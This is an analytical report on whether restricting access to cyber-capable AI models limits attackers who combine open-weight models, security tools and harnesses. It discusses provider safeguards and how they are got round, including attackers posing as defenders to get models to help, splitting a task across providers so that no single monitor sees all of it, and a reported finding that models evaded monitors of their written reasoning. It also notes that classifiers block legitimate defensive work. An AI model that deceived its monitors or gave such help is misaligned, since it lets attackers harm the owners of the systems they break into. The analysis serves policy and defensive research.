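# Restricting access to AI models as a way to contain offensive cyber capability built from open components

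## What is being restricted, by whom, and what would count as success

Several AI models can now find security flaws in widely used software and write working code that exploits them. Developers and governments have responded by limiting who may use those models. An *access restriction* is any rule or technical measure by which a developer, a provider or a state limits who may use a model, or what they may use it for. The best-known case dates from 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. The trouble with such a policy is that an attacker who cannot get the restricted model can download a different one, connect it to ordinary security tools and try to reach the same result.

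### How an intrusion proceeds

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that someone can abuse, such as a mistake in the code a popular web browser uses to display images. An intrusion that starts from such a flaw has roughly four stages. Someone finds the flaw. Someone writes an *exploit*, working code that uses the flaw to take control of the machine. The attacker then delivers the exploit, for instance by getting an office worker to open a web page. One laptop is rarely worth the effort, so the attacker finally moves through the office network to the machines that hold payroll or customer records.

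Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers to identify the chain's bottlenecks, which are the steps that stop most attackers. A model that helps with a bottleneck changes what an attacker can do much more than one that helps with a step that was already easy.

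The evidence that AI helps is strongest for finding flaws and building exploits. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic also reported that the model found nearly all the vulnerabilities, and built many exploits, without human steering. These are a developer's claims about its own product, but maintainers have since patched the examples it described, which is some evidence that the flaws were real.

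Language models can write fluent phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into opening something harmful), which could help attackers at the delivery stage. However, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no surge in phishing after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, and an industry count fell suddenly that spring, which the group behind the count attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. The difficulty of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing. These figures are a poor guide to phishing today because they are old and the models have changed a great deal, but the same reasoning applies to every other stage of an attack. A model's help with a task adds little if that task wasn't what limited attackers.

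Simulations test how well a model can move through a network. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a mock corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Because the attacker starts inside the network and no defender is watching, a high score is weaker evidence than it looks that a model could succeed against a well-defended company.

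### From unknown flaw to unpatched machine

The image flaw is a *zero-day* until the browser's makers have a fix. (Anthropic uses the word a little more narrowly, for flaws that the developers do not know about. Here it also covers flaws they know about but have not fixed.) If a researcher reports the flaw and the makers add a fix to their public code, it becomes an *n-day*, a flaw that is publicly known but still present on every machine that has not been updated. The *patch gap* is the time between the fix becoming visible in public code and reaching users. During that gap, an attacker no longer needs the skill to discover the flaw, because the fix reveals where it was.

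Researchers who report software flaws usually promise to keep them private for a fixed period so that the makers can fix them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic will shorten that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch appears, instead of 45. Its reason is that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. This suggests that Anthropic doubts that restricting its own model is enough to keep such bugs from being found, but the other model could be a rival's closed one as easily as a free download.

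### The model and what surrounds it

A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers. Anyone who wants its help with the image flaw has to send the request to the provider, which can monitor the request, refuse it or withdraw the account. A *closed model* is one whose developer keeps the parameters (the numbers, set in training, that hold what the model has learned) private. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters, run them privately and modify them. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take the helper home. Companies can host open-weight models too, but they then control only their own service and none of the copies elsewhere.

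A model by itself only produces text. The *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions, checks and other models. For the browser, the harness might supply the source code, a way to run tests, a record of what the model has already tried and a second model to check whether a claimed flaw is real. *Composition* means combining models, tools, a harness and human skill to produce a capability that none of them has alone. A moderately trained person with an open-weight model, free testing tools and a good harness may find the image flaw that the person or the model alone would have missed.

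*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that misses a flaw under one set-up may find it under a better one, so a measured score is a lower bound on its capability. AISI says it did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

Two quantities matter for policy. The *lag* is the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability that a closed model has reached. If a closed model can find flaws like the one in the browser in April, and an open-weight model first does so in October, the lag is six months. The *restriction gap* is how much more an attacker with a given harness could do at a given moment with the restricted model than with the best open model. The gap can be large even when the lag is short, if closed models have just made a jump. Something like that happened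 in April 2026, when AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest increases in cyber capability since its testing began.

### Four forms of restriction

The simplest form of restriction is withholding, where the developer decides not to release a model and picks the few outsiders who may try it. Anthropic chose eleven launch partners for Mythos Preview and over 40 further organisations that maintain critical software. The developer alone makes this decision, and it is the easiest restriction to relax. Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to the announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

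Under *vetted access*, users apply instead of being invited, and the provider gives them a more capable or less restricted model after checking who they are and what they want it for. The browser maker's security team would be an obvious candidate. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers of such access for security professionals. OpenAI runs a comparable programme, and Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A provider can close an account at any time, but the user will still have any exploits they saved.

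Developers can also put *safeguards* on a general release, including trained refusals, classifiers (programs that sort requests and block the dangerous ones), monitoring and account bans. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Everyone could use Fable, but a weaker model answered when the safeguards caught a risky query, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A request to Fable to turn the image flaw into an exploit would go to the weaker model. Only a small vetted group could use Mythos, which had some of those safeguards lifted.

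The provider sets the safeguards and can adjust them from week to week. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests in early testing than the previous version, while Anthropic said the protection was as strong as before. This control depends on the provider running the model. AISI points out that once the parameters are public, nobody can apply monitoring, classifiers or bans to every copy, and users can often undo trained refusals with little effort.

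Under government licensing, a state forbids certain users or exports, or requires a permit for them. The United States did this in June 2026 with a directive against foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and China proposed its own system in October. A state can lift such an order as quickly as it issued it, but it cannot recall copies that have already spread. The Chinese draft would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*).

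A developer that restricts a model today can still publish its parameters next month, but once it publishes them, it can no longer control who uses them. This is a good argument for restricting first when in doubt, though it is weaker if someone else publishes a comparable model in the meantime.

### The events of 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from general release and offers it to partners in Project Glasswing.
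- **June:** The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, releases GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model that AISI had tested at that point.
- **12 to 30 June:** The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline three days after launching them.
- **August:** Z.AI publishes the weights of GLM-5.3. It had first carried out security reviews and warned organisations of flaws in their systems, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.
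- **6 October:** Anthropic opens its three tiers of vetted access.
- **16 October:** China's commerce ministry drafts export bans or licences for 40 technologies, many of them in AI, and requires exporters to register at once, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
- **November:** Tencent releases its Hy4 model with reduced cyber functions. Ding and Anderson also report that Alibaba has launched its newest Qwen flagship without weights.
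- **19 November:** A US rule takes effect on overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). It restricts the means of training a model, not the use of one.
- **3 December:** DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are among the most popular, publishes a three-level policy for deciding when it may release weights, as 程 (2026) reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

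### What "effective" could mean

A developer or a state can restrict access to a hosted model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers can still combine open-weight models, ordinary tools, a harness and their own skill, so the question is how much less they can do than they could with free use of the restricted model. "Less" can mean four things, and the parties that restrict models do not all claim the same one.

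Prevention is the most ambitious goal. It would mean that nobody outside the permitted group has the capability while the restriction lasts. A single demonstration that an open-weight model in a good harness can do the same work would show that prevention has failed. Failed attempts, however many, can't prove that it has succeeded, because each might be a failure of elicitation. In June, more than 100 security specialists asked Washington to lift its directive, arguing among other things that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and weaponising them (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). The signatories know the tools, but they also wanted access to one of them restored. A side-by-side test with the same harness and targets would be needed to settle the point.

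In April, Anthropic claimed that the restriction would provide a delay. It expected such capabilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to have a head start, which AISI calls "preparation time". Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, understood the announcement in the same way and agreed with it. The evidence for delay is the time between the closed model reaching a level of capability and an open one reaching it. But the restriction does not cause this lag, because open-weight models would trail the closed ones even if every closed model were on general sale. The restriction stops attackers from using the better model in the meantime.

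Restricting access may also somewhat lengthen the lag before open models catch up. Some developers improve their models by training them on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that efforts to stop this practice are likely to affect some Chinese laboratories' intermediate releases fairly soon. A delay of any length helps only if defenders use it, and the browser's users will not have benefited if they still haven't updated when the open model arrives.

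A restriction could instead leave the capability within reach but make it more expensive to use. Showing this requires an estimate of the cost per successful attack, including wages, hardware, failed attempts and the work of building the harness. The cost per run can mislead. At advertised rates, AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models closest to it in performance, so pushing an attacker towards the open model may well lower the cost of each run. Any increase has to come from extra attempts and extra skilled labour. It also has to fall on a step that matters to the attacker's total cost. The phishing figures are relevant here because, if writing the email was never the expensive part, making it more expensive would have deterred few attackers.

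The last meaning is exclusion, where a restriction stops some attackers but not others. China's commerce ministry, in explaining its draft, cited misuse by non-state actors and malicious entities, and the American directive singled out foreign nationals. An average success rate cannot show whether such a measure works, because the effect differs by attacker. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that a capability score measures only part of a risk, which also depends on who adopts the tool, how often they use it and how much harm they can do. Researchers could run a trial with beginners, giving some the restricted model and others an open one, but the results would not show whether the restriction hinders a state intelligence service.

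Developers have paid more attention to low-skilled attackers than to skilled ones. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' danger thresholds mostly concern the low-skilled and generally leave out the skilled, well-funded groups that may be capable of the greatest harm. Evidence about those groups has to come from investigations of real intrusions. An intelligence service whose own staff found the image flaw years ago has little reason to apply for an account.

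## How much of the capability lies in the model and how much in the system around it

Suppose a small team wants to find the image flaw in the browser, using an open-weight model, free security tools and a harness that connects them. The browser's code is too long for the model to read at once, so a static analyser, a conventional tool that examines code without running it, first lists the functions that handle images from the web. The harness passes these functions to the model a few at a time. The model reads each one, suggests what might be wrong and writes an input that should trigger the fault. The harness then runs the browser on that input with a sanitizer, which reports when a program misuses memory. If nothing happens, the harness records the failure and the model tries something else. If the browser crashes, a team member decides whether the crash matters.

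The conventional tools in this example existed before language models. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), they were limited by the expert labour they required. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program many odd inputs until something breaks, but it reaches only the code for which somebody has written an entry point. A model can write those entry points for a whole codebase. It can also guess where a flaw might be, which used to take an experienced person, and choose the next step based on the last result. So the model mostly replaces the skilled labour between the tools, and the tools still do the same work as before.

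Purpose-built tools seem to help most with confirming a flaw. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports tests on commercial software without its source code. Agents already on the market came close to specialised ones at spotting flaws, but struggled to prove them in a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs) until the researchers gave them extra tools. The researchers' own system found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows and earned $203,000 in bounties. It took about 28,600 lines of code, so a good harness can take substantial engineering.

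A harness can drop real flaws as well as find them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) lists 13 ways this happens across 12 existing harnesses. Most of the examples come from two harnesses that the researchers maintain, so the count is little help in judging which products are worst.

### The restriction gap as a subtraction

Let P(model, harness) be the probability that a given model in a given harness succeeds at a task within a fixed budget. The notation is new here, and none of the studies below uses it. For an attacker who has harness h:

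restriction gap = P(restricted model, h) − P(best open model, h)

The comparison uses the same harness for the restricted model and the open one, because an attacker who obtains the restricted model keeps the tools and skills they already had. Comparing the restricted model in its developer's harness with an open model in a bare chat window would also measure the difference between the harnesses.

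The gap in success rate between a strong model and a weak one generally depends on the harness. It would be the same for every attacker only if the contributions of the model and the harness simply added up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack requires locating a flaw and then exploiting it, and that a strong model manages the exploit 90% of the time and a weak one 10%. With a harness that locates the flaw 20% of the time, the two models succeed in 18% and 2% of attempts, a gap of 16 percentage points. With a harness that locates it 80% of the time, they succeed in 72% and 8%, a gap of 64 points. The better harness helps the strong model more because the weak one usually fails to exploit the flaw even after it has been located.

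A harness can also narrow the gap between a weak model and a strong one by supplying something that the weak model lacks and the strong one can work out unaided, such as a map of how the parts of a program connect. Only experiments can show whether this effect outweighs the opposite one for a given task.

*Ulysses* (2026) describes a harness for exploiting web applications. Its agent exploited 4 of 25 applications without help and 10 when the researchers told it where the flaw was, so locating the flaw was one obstacle. It still failed on the other 15, and flaws that were behind a login or took several steps to exploit remained difficult.

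### One small model, with and without its pipeline

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, kept the model fixed and removed most of the harness. Their model has 1.2 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. They planted nine flaws, each of a different kind, in a program of about 550 lines, along with harmless code that might fool a keyword search. In the full pipeline, seven copies of the model and a pattern-matching tool examined the source code, and the program then ran on hand-written test inputs under a sanitizer. The pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

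The researchers then switched off the hand-written inputs, the pattern matching and a step that tidied up the labels. They credited the model with a flaw only if it cited the right line of code or wrote an input that crashed the program. It cited two of the nine lines and named the type of flaw correctly for one of them. None of its inputs caused a crash.

| | Without the hand-built parts | Full pipeline |
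|---|---|---|
| No model | Nothing to test | Not tested |
| 1.2-billion-parameter model | 0 of 9 by crash, 2 of 9 by cited line | 9 of 9 |
| Larger open-weight model | Not tested | Not tested |
| Restricted model | Not tested | Not tested |

Calculating a restriction gap requires the bottom two rows, which are empty. Even if they were filled in, the right-hand column could not show an advantage for the restricted model, because that column already contains the maximum score of nine out of nine.

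It also matters that the researchers did not test the pipeline without a model. In their own breakdown, they credited the model's code reading with only one of the nine flaws, and a conventional component had already found that one. The pipeline might therefore have scored nine without any model. The experiment is good evidence for Riegler and colleagues' main point, that people can mistake a system's score for its model's score, but much weaker evidence that a good harness makes a weak model strong.

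They acknowledge that they used a single target and revised the pipeline over five versions against the same nine flaws, so the perfect score largely reflects tuning. An earlier version scored 100% because it was reading the answers in the program's comments. They also didn't vary the size of the model, so they do not claim that systems matter more than models. They do defend the difference in results between the two configurations, because no amount of work on the pipeline would make the unaided model find the flaws. From this they argue that whoever builds a harness should have a duty to assess it, though they grant that building theirs took expertise that most attackers lack.

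### Several models in one harness

To find out whether a better harness narrows the gap, researchers must vary the model too. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) did this in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, using DeepSec, an open-source harness from Vercel Labs. They scanned a production codebase whose flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have learned them from published reports. They gave four models either a minimal prompt, a prompt engineered for security work, or the engineered prompt plus a map of how the code's functions connect and where data flows. They also tried five other kinds of context, with mixed results. The table shows the average number of confirmed security flaws per run.

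| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 (low-cost) | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B (small, open-weight) | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.1 by 49.5 flaws with the minimal prompt, by 15 with the engineered prompt, and by 38 with the engineered prompt and the code map together. The gap between the two models varied more than threefold depending on the harness.

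Adding to a harness can also make it worse. The code map lowered the yield of three of the four models compared with the engineered prompt alone. Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared the map with the minimal prompt, weighting the flaws by severity. The map raised this score by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5. This is what one would expect if the harness mostly supplies what strong models can already work out.

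These figures are rough because each averages two runs, and a model's yield with the minimal prompt could shift by a third between runs. GLM-5.1's cost per run rose from about $13 to $71 with the engineered prompt, so part of its large gain may reflect more work. Its share of false reports also rose, from 13% to 28%. On a separate set of 21 known flaws in other software, the code map helped every model by only one or two cases, too few to tell which model benefited most.

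Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran a wider comparison of 24 configurations with the engineered prompt. GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, averaged 121 confirmed flaws per run, more than any closed model. The best closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 105.5 but found slightly more flaws rated critical or high. It cost $0.11 per confirmed flaw, against $0.87 for GLM-5.3. The models assigned the severity ratings themselves, and maintainers' feedback suggests that they usually overrated their findings. The harness also varied somewhat, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models ran inside their developers' own coding agents and GLM-5.3 ran inside a different one.

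None of the 24 was a Mythos model. GPT-5.5 is a possible stand-in, since Riegler and colleagues cite AISI scores on expert-level cyber tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. If the two are equally good at finding flaws in code like this, an attacker with DeepSec and GLM-5.3 would have gained nothing from Mythos Preview at that stage. An average over other tasks is weak support for that assumption, and the two models may well differ at building exploits.

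The phrase "best open model" needs care because an attacker can use more than one. Over two runs, all the configurations together found 265 distinct flaws. GLM-5.3 found 160 of them, and 38 of the 265 were found by just one model. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that two open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM 5.1, together matched the closed Claude Opus 4.7 on ten penetration-testing scenarios (practice targets that a model has to break into). The pair had twice the budget of either model alone. The second term of the subtraction should therefore be the best combination of open models that the attacker can afford.

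Two security companies have reached similar results on a smaller scale. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 39% at detecting flaws that let one user open another user's records, Claude Code scored 32%, and Semgrep's own pipeline scored 53 to 61%. The score combines how many flaws a tool finds with how many of its reports are right. Semgrep describes the two lower scores as coming from models given only a prompt, but Claude Code is itself a harness. Semgrep also sells the pipeline that scored highest. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* found that, with the right harness, a small model running on a Mac laptop produced about as many findings on two applications as much larger cloud models did. The number of findings is a weak measure because it can include many false reports.

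### Automating the design of the harness

If harnesses matter this much, software that designs them helps an attacker. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AgentFlow. It treats the harness as a program that it can rewrite, changing which agents exist, what instructions and tools each one has, how they pass information and what happens after a failure. After an attempt, AgentFlow uses signals from the target software to work out which part of the harness was at fault, then changes that part and tries again.

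With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, AgentFlow scored 84.3% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, beating every entry in the public ranking at the time. Riegler and colleagues report that the publicly ranked harnesses scored from about 20% to 80% with the model held fixed. That range is wide, but it depends on how bad the worst entry is, and the tasks are general computing work, not attacks. A capable attacker would choose among the good harnesses, which presumably differ less.

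The result on Google's Chrome browser bears more directly on access restrictions. AgentFlow, using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, found ten zero-days in Chrome, and Google confirmed all ten. Two were critical flaws of the kind that can let an attacker escape the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Riegler and colleagues report that the run used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours. That much computing is beyond the means of a hobbyist but well within those of a state or a large company.

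If restricting Mythos Preview was meant to prevent outsiders from finding critical flaws in a major browser, the Chrome result shows that it could not succeed. Liu and colleagues did not run Mythos Preview in the same harness on the same target, so we don't know how many flaws it would have found or how large the restriction gap is.

Provos, who added the 27-year-old flaw to OpenBSD in 1998, used far less computing power in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*. In his harness, a coordinating agent keeps a journal of what the other agents have tried and decides which to run next, but never reads the code under examination. Provos first used Anthropic's models. When he replaced them with GLM 5.1 and left the rest unchanged, the system found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library.

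An investigation took about 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $150 with Claude Opus 4.6 or $30 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM 5.1 averaged 27 million tokens, but its tokens are cheaper, so Provos puts the cost in the same range as Sonnet's. The weaker model therefore compensated by working longer, at little extra cost compared with Sonnet.

The harness seems to help only models above a minimum level of ability. A smaller model that Provos tried could not run the workflow at all. He also used the closed Claude Opus 4.7 and his own judgement to establish how serious GLM 5.1's discovery was. Although his title includes the words "any model", his results support the narrower claim that a good open-weight model could find a flaw and show that it was real, while a stronger model and an expert were still useful for judging its severity.

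A harness is also more dangerous if it works with models other than the one it was designed for. *MetaVul* (2026) describes a way to test this by searching automatically for good harnesses with one model and then trying them on others. If harnesses transfer well, an attacker can download one and benefit from each new open-weight model without redesigning anything, as Provos did by hand.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview's showcase flaws

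Within two days of Anthropic's April announcement, Fort, the founder of a rival company, challenged the idea that finding flaws like those Anthropic had showcased required a restricted model. His company, AISLE, sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave the code relevant to some of the showcased flaws to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. He argued that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a competitor would find the system harder to copy.

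All eight models found the 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Results were uneven on the much subtler 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, reconstructed the whole problem and proposed essentially the correct fix, and Kimi K2 came close. Fort graded the others from B+ down to F. The model that got the F had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but declared the OpenBSD code robust. He calls this pattern jagged because a model's rank on one task is a poor guide to its rank on another.

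There are several good objections to reading this as a replication of Anthropic's result. The most important is that Fort had already isolated the flawed function, whereas Anthropic's model started from an entire operating system. Fort's models also received background on where the function's input came from. Fort acknowledges this but argues that a well-designed harness would isolate the code anyway. That may be right, but his test did not show a harness doing it, and the *Ulysses* results suggest that locating the flaw can be a large part of the problem.

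Another objection came from a reader, Chase Brower, who gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function and found that the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in every run on the original, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. Its three correct answers on one repaired function are weak evidence that it rarely raises false alarms, because a model with a 30% false-alarm rate would get all three right about a third of the time.

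False alarms matter because almost all code is safe. Ordinary functions should confuse a model less than a freshly repaired one does, but in a codebase with one flawed function and 10,000 safe ones, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100 false reports. Fort takes this as support for his view, since the surrounding system has to filter them out. It does support the view that the system is necessary, but it also means that the eight-out-of-eight result, on code known to be flawed, is little evidence of how the same models would do alone on a whole codebase.

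Exploiting a flaw is also a different task from finding it. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and their answers showed a fair understanding of the protections involved. None proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to overcome the main practical obstacle. Some suggested alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Fort says the experiment does not show open models discovering the flaw and building a working exploit for it on their own.

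Fort's later reply, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, limits the claim to finding and fixing flaws and cites AISLE's public record. AISLE found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities that the encryption library OpenSSL disclosed across three releases. The advisories for the April release credit AISLE with five and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. In FreeBSD, Fort counts three for each company. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, whose team judged only one of five vulnerabilities reported from a Mythos scan to be real, and considered it minor.

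Fort is a founder promoting his company, but the software's maintainers confirmed the flaws, so these credits are much better evidence than the test on isolated code. They show that a system built on widely available models can find flaws that experts had missed for decades.

It still doesn't measure the restriction gap. The public credits don't show how long each company searched or what it spent, and Fort acknowledges that Anthropic may have reported flaws that are not yet public. AISLE has also used a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its record doesn't come from open-weight models alone. An attacker who downloads the same models doesn't get AISLE's system. We also don't know what AISLE would find if it used Mythos Preview in that system. If it found far more, both Fort and Anthropic could be right.

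Much of the disagreement is about whether finding flaws depends on search or insight. Fort compares it to looking for lost keys in a huge building, where a hundred competent people can do as well as one genius. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time reaches about 95% after 60 attempts, while one that succeeds half the time reaches 97% after five. The weaker model is therefore cheaper to use if each of its attempts costs less than about a twelfth as much.

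Repeated attempts do not help if p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero. A model that always judges the OpenBSD code to be safe will not find the flaw however many times it tries. Something also has to recognise the one success among 60 attempts, and a model's own judgement is unreliable for this. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model re-check its own reports, and later review judged 680 of 1,232 rejected reports to be correct, although many were duplicates of findings the model had kept. A crash under a sanitizer is much better evidence. Repeated search therefore works better for flaws that cause a detectable failure when the program runs than for other flaws.

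### Finding flaws and building exploits

None of these studies put a restricted model and an open-weight model into the same harness on the same targets, so the gap between them remains unmeasured. For finding flaws, indirect evidence suggests that the gap is fairly small for an attacker with a good harness and a good open-weight model. GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the generally available closed models, and AgentFlow and Provos used open-weight models to find real flaws in heavily tested software. The gap is probably larger for an attacker with a poor harness, as GLM-5.1's results with the minimal prompt suggest.

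The evidence on exploits, however, suggests that much of the capability lies in the model. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never reached the final stage of running code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), whose targets include the same engine, left open-weight models out of its analysis of effort because they had too few confirmed successes. But it ran each family of models in a different harness, which may explain some of the shortfall.

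Better elicitation might shrink this difference. Fort expects it to, because his models had no tools and could not test their ideas. The results in DeepSec also show how far a weak set-up can understate an open-weight model's ability. To test this, researchers could tune one harness with equal effort for each model, give both models the same budget to find and exploit unpublished flaws, and score the two tasks separately. They should also record the hours of expert work, which most of these studies leave out even though an attacker would need that work too.

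Until somebody does this, it is reasonable to think that restricting a model hinders building exploits more than finding flaws. An attacker needs to do both for a zero-day. For an n-day, the published fix already shows where the flaw is, so the advantage in building exploits accounts for nearly all of the gap.

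## How providers gate their models, and what this costs defenders

Suppose an engineer on the browser maker's security team has found the image flaw and asks a hosted model to write an exploit, because the team needs to know how urgent the fix is. An attacker who had found the same flaw could send an identical request. The provider has several chances to tell the two apart, from before either opens an account until some time after the model has answered.

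### What each layer has to go on

A provider can start by checking identity. OpenAI requires individuals who want fewer refusals on security work to prove who they are, hold a paid plan and register a physical security key. Companies can instead go through a single review of the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. The identity check ties the account to a real person or company, and the key makes the account harder to steal, but neither shows what the person will later do with the access. For companies, the provider also relies on the company's administrators to choose which employees get access.

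The account's tier then determines which models the engineer can use and how readily those models refuse. OpenAI allows its less restricted tiers to be used only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. But providers assign tiers to customers, and a single request rarely proves who owns the machine it concerns.

Next, the model itself may refuse. Its decision rests on little besides the conversation, and an attacker can claim to work for the browser maker just as the engineer can. The broadcaster CNA reported in July that attackers in recent AI-assisted breaches had tricked models into treating the work as legitimate defence.

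Classifiers can also block legitimate defensive work, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI gave several models requests for advanced offensive work, such as building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, answered 1.5% of them with the classifiers on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less, answered 95%. Sol's training was therefore enough to block nearly all of these requests, even without the classifiers.

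This test measures willingness more than skill. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes Sol as succeeding in 1.5% of the requests, but this does not show that the cyber version is some sixty times better at hacking. On a separate test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, OpenAI found that Sol did best within the standard step limit. The requests in the first test also came from the more dangerous kinds of security work, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the models refuse to review code or analyse logs.

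A provider can pass a request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle* lists this among OpenAI's precautions, and Anthropic's Fable 5 does it with cybersecurity questions. The classifier that decides which requests to pass on will flag some legitimate ones, but a wrongly flagged engineer still gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure covers everyone who uses Fable, so a security team probably gets the weaker model far more often.

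Monitoring can use more context because the provider can review an account's activity over days or weeks, but only the activity it can see. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests, and others use a model through another company's platform. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI might limit access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier specialised model, in both cases because it would know less about the user and their purpose. For its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tells customers with zero data retention to set up a system it calls Private Safety Processing.

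Providers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In its safety report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that models of this class could evade such monitors, mostly in tests where it had told them to. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall, so the finding is mainly a reason not to rely on such monitoring alone.

A ban on the account is the last layer, and it can follow only once monitoring has turned up misuse.

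### A task split between several models

Each of these layers covers only one provider's traffic. An attacker's harness can split the work between different companies' models and run the rest on an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware. Each provider then sees only a fragment, which can look like an ordinary programming request, such as asking how a browser decodes an image. Research on combining models has found that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe alone. A provider could search its own records for related fragments, but it can't see the ones sent elsewhere.

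Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that responsibility for an autonomous hacking agent is spread across its users, the providers of its models and the builders of its harness, among others. In the browser example, the attacker may be the only one who knows the whole task.

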